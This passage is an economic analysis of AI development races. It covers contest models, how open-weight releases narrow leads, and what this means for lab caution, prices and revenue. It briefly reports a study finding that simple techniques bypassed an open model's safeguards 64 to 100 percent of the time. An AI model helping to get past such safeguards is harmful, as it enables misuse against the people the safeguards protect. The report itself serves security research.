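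In both of these models the highest score always wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a contest in which the weaker side keeps some chance, and that chance depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. This is the logit contest that Gan uses for AI labs. With two labs, a prize of Π and a lead of L months, the leader wins with probability

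p = 1/(1 + exp(−κL)),

where κ is decisiveness. One more month of progress raises a lab's expected winnings by

κΠp(1 − p).

Hirshleifer shows that this marginal gain is always the same for both sides if they value the prize equally, and it is largest when they are level. In the paper's military comparison, an army that grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger gains far more than one that was already much stronger.

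When the labs are level, p(1 − p) is a quarter, so a fall in the prize of 1 − 4p(1 − p) offsets closing a gap completely. At Gan's baseline decisiveness of κ = 0.075, a lab that is twelve months ahead wins 71 percent of the time, and an 18 percent smaller prize offsets the loss of its lead. At κ = 0.5, a lab that is only six months ahead wins 95 percent of the time, and the prize must be about 82 percent smaller to offset the loss of its lead.

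| Change in the lead | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months to 6 | 14% | 57% | 95% |
| 6 months to 0 | 5% | 29% | 82% |
| 12 months to 0 | 18% | 69% | 99% |

Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 1.08 in the first column of percentages, 1.22 in the second and 1.65 in the third. A leader has good reason to hurry when decisiveness is low, even if it is a year ahead, so losing the lead barely changes its incentives. When decisiveness is high, a six-month lead makes winning nearly certain, so the leader can be careful until a rival narrows the gap.

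These figures hold constant the reward for an extra month of speed, but speed itself can still change. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun find that at most one player makes any effort in equilibrium when luck plays a large or moderate part, and that some players choose their effort at random when it plays a small part. A small change in the prize can therefore make a player stop racing.

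In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two evenly matched players compete for a prize of 100 with a decisiveness of 0.04 per unit of effort. The first unit of effort costs 1 and raises a player's expected winnings by at most 0.04 × 100/4 = 1, so neither player makes any effort. Any smaller prize would have the same result. Hirshleifer contrasts this with contests in which success depends on the ratio of the two efforts. In those contests, the slightest effort beats none, so no positive prize is small enough to stop the race.

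Emery-Xu and colleagues add the same kind of luck to a race where developers trade safety for speed. With a starting prize of 1, the prize must fall further to offset a closed gap in their model than in the simple logit contest, for a leader with the same chance of winning. At a decisiveness of m = 10, a leader 0.6 ahead in capability wins about 82 percent of the time, and offsetting the loss of that lead requires a 59 percent fall in the prize, compared with 42 percent in the simple contest. At m = 5, the leader wins about 71 percent of the time, and the required falls are 31 and 18 percent. As long as no developer reaches total safety, the required fall in their model depends only on m multiplied by the gap, so doubling m has the same effect as doubling the gap. As luck disappears, the required fall approaches 100 percent, which is the ratio rule's result for level rivals.

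Something similar happens if labs pay for speed with a higher risk of losing everything, as they do in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab there compares the gain from an extra month with everything it expects to have if there is no catastrophe, including the business B that it keeps whoever wins. For two labs, the gain as a share of that total is

κΠp(1 − p)/(Πp + B),

where p is the lab's own chance of winning. With κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B, a month is worth 1.5 percent to a lab that is a year ahead and 2.5 percent to its rival. If they draw level, it is worth 2.25 percent to both. Closing the gap makes the leader hurry more and the laggard slightly less, because the laggard now has more to lose.

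To keep the leader's figure at 1.5 percent, Π would have to fall by 57 percent, about three times the fall needed in the simple logit contest. A smaller prize leaves the leader with less to lose in a catastrophe, which cancels part of the benefit. The same cut would lower the laggard's figure from 2.5 percent to 1.5 percent. A 26 percent cut would be enough to keep the two labs' average unchanged.

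### When another contender joins

An open release can also bring in new contenders without changing the gap between the top two. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, starting from three teams with a prize of 1 and µ = 1. It first shows the effect of adding two teams and halving the prize, then how far the prize must fall to offset the addition of one or two teams.

| What teams know | Disaster risk, 3 teams, prize 1 | Disaster risk, 5 teams, prize 0.5 | Break-even fall, 3 to 5 teams | Break-even fall, 3 to 4 teams |
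|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.67 | 0.60 | 40% | 25% |
| Their own | 0.75 | 0.72 | 42% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |

Halving the prize slightly more than offsets two extra teams in all three cases. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, safety depends on en, the prize times the number of teams. If the number of teams rises from three to five, the prize must therefore fall to three fifths of its old value to keep safety the same.

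If teams know only their own capability, how careful a team of given capability is depends on e(n − 1), which doubles when the number of teams, n, goes from three to five. The prize would therefore have to halve to keep such a team equally careful. A smaller cut would keep the overall risk the same, because the best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of three, and more capable teams take more care. When all capabilities are public, two extra teams shrink the average lead by a third, so the prize has to fall by a third too.

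The calibrated race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* requires a larger fall in the prize. Adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle for another month of delay from 8.25 to 10.6 percent. To return the hurdle to 8.25 percent, the prize share Π/(Π + 4B) must be 0.322, so Π must fall from 3B to 1.90B, or by about 37 percent. Offsetting a fifth lab as well would require a fall of 49 percent from the original prize.

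All of this assumes that B stays the same. If a release reduces B and Π by the same percentage, the prize share with four labs stays at 3/7 and the hurdle at 10.6 percent, so no cut of this kind offsets the fourth lab. A fall in decisiveness still would. If κ drops by a quarter, from 0.075 to 0.056, the hurdle returns to 8.25 percent whether or not profits change. An open release that makes it easy for customers to switch could therefore calm this race even if its effect on profits can't.

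The 37 percent figure also depends on the assumption that the labs divide a fixed amount of hazard between them. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, interpolating between the paper's results suggests that Π would have to fall by just under 30 percent to return the overall probability of catastrophe to 75 percent.

### Which assumption fits which race

Customers' choices give today's AI companies little reason to think that a small lead wins the whole market. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied usage between January and April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Apps often used several models at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular there than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored 60 percent on a coding benchmark and Gemini scored 73 percent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it visibly replaced the company's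 previous model but not its rivals' models.

The data leave out people who use chatbots directly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was at first available on OpenRouter only with usage limits. But the data are consistent with *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which surveyed a technically minded group of 237 chatbot users and found that 82 percent had used at least two models in the previous six months. A market where people use several models resembles the logit contest with a low κ, where a modest fall in the prize can offset a much narrower gap.

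Evidence about sales can't show how decisive a lead would be in a race between states, or in the last stage of AI development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first developer to have AI systems do most AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. On that view κ is very high, so the ratio rule or the last column of the logit table fits better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state might need a swift and very large lead to overpower a rival, such as one that would undermine the rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival with slightly weaker AI might still be able to defend itself.

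If that is right, narrowing the gap can make a race calmer even if the prize does not fall. Suppose the leader has an even chance of dominating its rival when it is twelve months ahead, and that chance changes with the lead as it does at κ = 0.5. Another month of lead is then worth 12.5 percent of the prize at twelve months, but only 2.3 percent at six, where domination is very unlikely. Narrowing the lead from eighteen months to twelve, however, would raise the value of another month from 2.3 to 12.5 percent. A close rival is most dangerous when it brings the lead near the point where the outcome is most in doubt, which need not be a tie.

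No source measures how large a lead would be decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, therefore tries several values for two equally capable countries that have agreed to pause development. Each must be able to detect a secret advance by the other and respond before it becomes decisive, and growing computing power shortens the time available. In Gan's example, the countries can't sustain a pause at all if a six-month lead is decisive. They can sustain one for about six months if the decisive lead is nine months, about a year if it is twelve months, and almost two years if it is eighteen months.

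Beliefs about the prize may matter as much as its true size. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners. An open release that convinces governments the race is close could encourage the same corner-cutting, even if a small lead turned out to be worth little.

The required fall in the prize also depends on how developers gain speed. The auction model suits a contest to build data centres, where a developer can put a price on catching up and can't recover the money if it loses. It is less useful for skipped safety tests, because a developer that skips them loses almost nothing unless something goes wrong. Models in which speed raises the chance of disaster fit that case better, and they mostly require a larger fall in the prize.

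| Rule | Change | Break-even fall in the prize | Assumption that drives it | AI race it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead ÷ prize | Lead halves | 50% | The highest score always wins, and speed costs safety | A final sprint in which rivals can see each other and a small lead is decisive |
| Prize − lead | Lead falls from 4 to 2, prize starts at 10 | 20% | Catching up costs a fixed sum that losers can't recover | A contest to outspend rivals on chips and data centres |
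| Logit, κ = 0.075 | 12-month lead closes | 18% | A lead shifts the odds only slightly | Competition for customers who use several models |
| Logit, κ = 0.5 | 6-month lead closes | 82% | Six months nearly settles the outcome | A race between states, if small leads are decisive |
| Prize × number of teams | 3 teams become 5 | 40% | Nobody knows who is ahead | Early research with no proven method |
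| Gan's hurdle, B fixed | 3 labs become 4 | 37% | Each lab's other business keeps its value | Labs inside large companies with other income |
| Gan's hurdle, B falls with Π | 3 labs become 4 | No fall is enough | The release hits the prize and the business equally | Labs that live only from selling models |

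## How far open releases have narrowed gaps and reduced profits since 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Since then the best open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed ones by two to seven months, depending on who measures and what they test. Prices have also fallen, but Anthropic, the closed developer with the most detailed public accounts, earns many times what it did before R1.

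### The gap in months

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the release of the first public closed model with the same score and the release of the open model's weights. The lag fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but other releases don't fit a steady narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, half a year before R1, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

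Estimates of the gap vary less when they average over several models. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models three months behind the leading models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For early 2026, its average lag was four months, and the gap had grown from about 7 index points to 8.

The gap is usually wider in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

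| Open models | Ability tested | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | general | 130 days | Raschka |
| Average, October 2025 | general | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Average, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open models, September 2026 | visual reasoning | 7 months | Epoch AI |
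| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | general | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | general | 175 days | Raschka |

Some of the spread comes from developers' choices. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. A cybersecurity test of that model would therefore understate what Moonshot can build.

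*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public test data, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private test data. One likely reason is that developers can train towards questions they can see. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which is hard to reconcile with Raschka's figures. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considers closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

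A small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was then 256 days old, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was 153 days old. If K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 and its lag would have been over three months longer. K2.6's confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, is too wide to rule out either case.

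A count that starts from public availability also leaves out models that a leader has built but restricted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), reported that Z.ai's open model could also build exploits autonomously. Raschka's method would not count Mythos Preview, so it would make the leader look less advanced than it was. The long delays between training and release, described earlier, have the same effect.

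### The leader's nearest rival

In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second-ranked developer, whether that developer's models are open or closed. Most published figures instead measure the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, and the two gaps can differ a lot.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 55 points in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ratings, as quoted by Willison, when Moonshot began selling access to it in October 2026. Anthropic's best model had 58, and the best from OpenAI and Google had 53. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese technology column, points out that the gap between closed and open models shrank from 12 points to 3. But Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival shrank only from 5 points to 3. If these points measured capability as the formal model defines it, the prize would have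 to fall by 40 percent to offset Anthropic's smaller lead. Mistakenly using the gap between closed and open models would put the required fall at 75 percent.

The release made no difference to the lead on Epoch AI's index because two closed developers had already reduced it to zero. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

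The gap between K3.1 Pro and the closed leaders soon widened again. A week after the weights were released, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 166 for Fable 5.1. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the tests in that index may explain part of the difference. Raschka's measure of the best open model's lag rose from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after the release because no better open model appeared.

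An open release narrows the gap suddenly, and the gap then grows until the next release. Formal models in which developers choose a safety level once can use only one value for the gap, and the average over a year may differ greatly from the gap when a developer decides how long to test.

### Prices and usage

R1 cost about a thirtieth as much as o1, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's list. K3.1 Pro is much closer in price to its closed rivals. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens for it. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5.

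A job with 4 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $18 on either K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol, and $36 on Opus 5.5. If all three models needed the same number of tokens, switching to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would halve an Opus customer's bill but save a GPT-6.1 Sol customer nothing. Moonshot also sells a faster version at twice the price, which would cost the same as Opus 5.5.

The discount may have shrunk because closed developers cut their prices towards the cost of serving a free model, which would mean that open releases have taken rents from them. Or Moonshot may be able to charge more because its model is nearly as good as theirs. Both may be true, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the price lists alone. For Moonshot's model, the lists also give only the price Moonshot charges, and other companies may serve the published weights for less.

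Open models may win customers mainly for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that their share of the API market will grow in repetitive automation tasks. If these tasks sell at low prices, open models could process a large share of all tokens while earning a much smaller share of revenue.

Some buyers of closed models are considering a switch to cheaper models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching "existential" and says that some open models are as good. Anthropic's sales kept rising after this warning about what customers might do.

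Weaker closed developers have probably lost more than the leaders, because free models match their products sooner. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index in March 2026, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher 34 days later. No open model matched OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, at the time. OpenAI sells both models, but a developer whose best system was at the level of GPT-5.4 mini would have had nothing better than a free model to sell. This is inferred from test scores, and confirming it would require such a developer's revenue figures. The difference matters for safety because a release that destroys the value of coming second can make the runner-up more reckless, even while the leader prospers.

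### Revenue, margins and the value of winning

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion just before R1's release and $9 billion one year later, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It reached $47 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized.

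OpenAI's figures are less complete. The news site TensorFeed reports revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, with an operating loss of $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI therefore has no current profits for open releases to reduce, though it may still expect large profits later.

The leaders' revenue could have grown rapidly even if open models took most of their rents, because demand was rising so fast. Suppose open models kept Anthropic's prices 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been but didn't change how much it sold. Its third-quarter revenue would then have been $4.2 billion higher without them, at $21 billion. Its adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11 percent, so the extra revenue would have more than tripled its profit.

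The 20 percent is invented, and there is no published figure to use instead. Anthropic's margins did fall in the third quarter, but the company attributes this mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Revenue was 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, points out that better hardware, or fuller use of it, can also make a price cut possible. Isolating the effect of an open release therefore requires comparing the price and serving cost of the same model before and after the release.

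Growth also slowed in the third quarter, to 45 percent over three months. Kimi K3 had come out shortly before, but Mowshowitz points to closed rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which impressed customers, and to several Anthropic models that people disliked. In April, Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Axios. These shifts between the two companies within half a year make it harder to tell how open models affected either one.

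A company's valuation is closer to the value of winning than its quarterly profit is. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion by June 2026, while open models trailed by about four months. PitchBook calculates that to justify the higher figure, the company would need 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. That revenue would be seven to ten times its revenue in May. Most of the valuation therefore depends on future profits, and an open release lowers it mainly by reducing the margins investors expect in 2030.

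Anthropic's valuation averages over futures in which it finishes first, second or far behind, so it is not the same as the prize. If investors came to believe that several companies would all do well, the valuation could rise while the prize fell.

### What leaders did after close releases

Public safety commitments expanded in the year after R1's release, whereas one would expect them to weaken if R1 had made the leaders less careful. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The models' growing abilities explain these safeguards better than competition from R1 does. A framework is only a plan, though, and a company can publish one while shortening its tests.

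Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is stronger evidence of caution, because the company gave up sales to most customers when general open models were only about four months behind. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable open model arrived. In their tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3 64 to 100 percent of the time.

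This case suggests a link between the gap and safety that the race models leave out. A narrower gap makes caution riskier for the leader, because a rival may overtake, and it also shortens the time during which caution protects anyone. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one. Had GLM-5.3 arrived after one month instead of five, defenders would have had far less time and Anthropic less reason to hold back. Uren (2026) already made that argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

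On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow development. Within nine hours that day, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). More than 1,300 computer scientists later signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

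The closed leaders had similar capabilities at the time, and evenly matched firms can sustain pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But Fudenberg and Koh wrote that paper in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the call doesn't test their model. A cause that is easier to document is the departure of the researcher Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic a few days before the call, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

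The timing also makes it unlikely that a sudden threat from open models triggered the call. According to 佘, Chinese developers had released no flagship model since Kimi K3, and K3.1 Pro appeared six weeks after the call. Open competition may have contributed more gradually. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their rents. A leader facing cheap rivals has a commercial reason to favour rules that bind everyone, in addition to any concern about safety.

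The calls did not stop new releases. OpenAI and Anthropic launched flagship models in September, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 in November. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described putting the agreement into practice as the harder task. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company in its filing but will not slow down alone. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves. This behaviour is consistent with pacing and racing both being equilibria, but also with the companies never having meant to slow down.

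There is also no clear sign that the release of K3.1 Pro hurried Anthropic's next launch. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was available by 9 June and Fable 5.1 by 1 September, 84 days later. Fable 5.2 came out at most 71 days after that, and within a week of the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. A week is too short to train a model, but a company could bring a planned launch forward in that time. Two intervals are too few to distinguish a response to K3.1 Pro from ordinary variation in launch timing.

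Spending also gives little evidence of restraint. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in July that the company would invest its high margins in new models to extend its lead over closed and open competitors. If so, lower profits could slow a leader by leaving it less to invest. Models in which developers choose only how careful to be omit this effect. Anthropic would feel it slowly, because it had $131 billion on hand.

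Better evidence would come from counting the days each company spent testing similar models before and after an unexpected open release, then comparing companies whose products gained a close free substitute with companies whose products did not. If testing time changed only in the first group, it would be hard to attribute the change to new regulation, a researcher's resignation or the arrival of more dangerous capabilities.

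### Which model inputs the figures can fill

Commey faces a similar problem in modeling when to release weights, and keeps public release records separate from the numbers used to calibrate the model. The race models should also keep the two separate.

| Input | What the figures supply | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | Two to seven months between public models | The gap between unreleased systems, and how long full safety would take |
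| Value of first place, W | Rising revenue and valuations | What the leader would earn if there were no open models |
| Value of second place, L | Sales of closed developers that are nearly level | What a loser would earn after a rival had finished first |
| Existing value lost in a disaster, K | The size of a developer's present business | Everything else it would lose, including lives |
| Decisiveness, κ or m | Nothing | How far a month's lead raises the chance of finishing first |

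The gap has the best data, but the estimates still produce a wide range of safety levels in the Armstrong model. Suppose full safety would delay the leader by a year, the prize e is 0.5 and the nearest rival is an open-weight developer. A lead of 64 days then equals 0.18 units of capability and gives the leader a safety level of 0.35. If the leader also has an unreleased model 114 days ahead of its public one, its true lead is 178 days and its safety level could be 0.98. With a lead of six and a half months, as in cybersecurity, the leader would take every precaution. If another closed laboratory is level with the leader, as on Epoch AI's index in October, the safety level is 0 however far behind the open developer is.

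The figures don't establish whether the prize has grown or shrunk. Open models may have reduced current profits while the expected value of finishing first rose.
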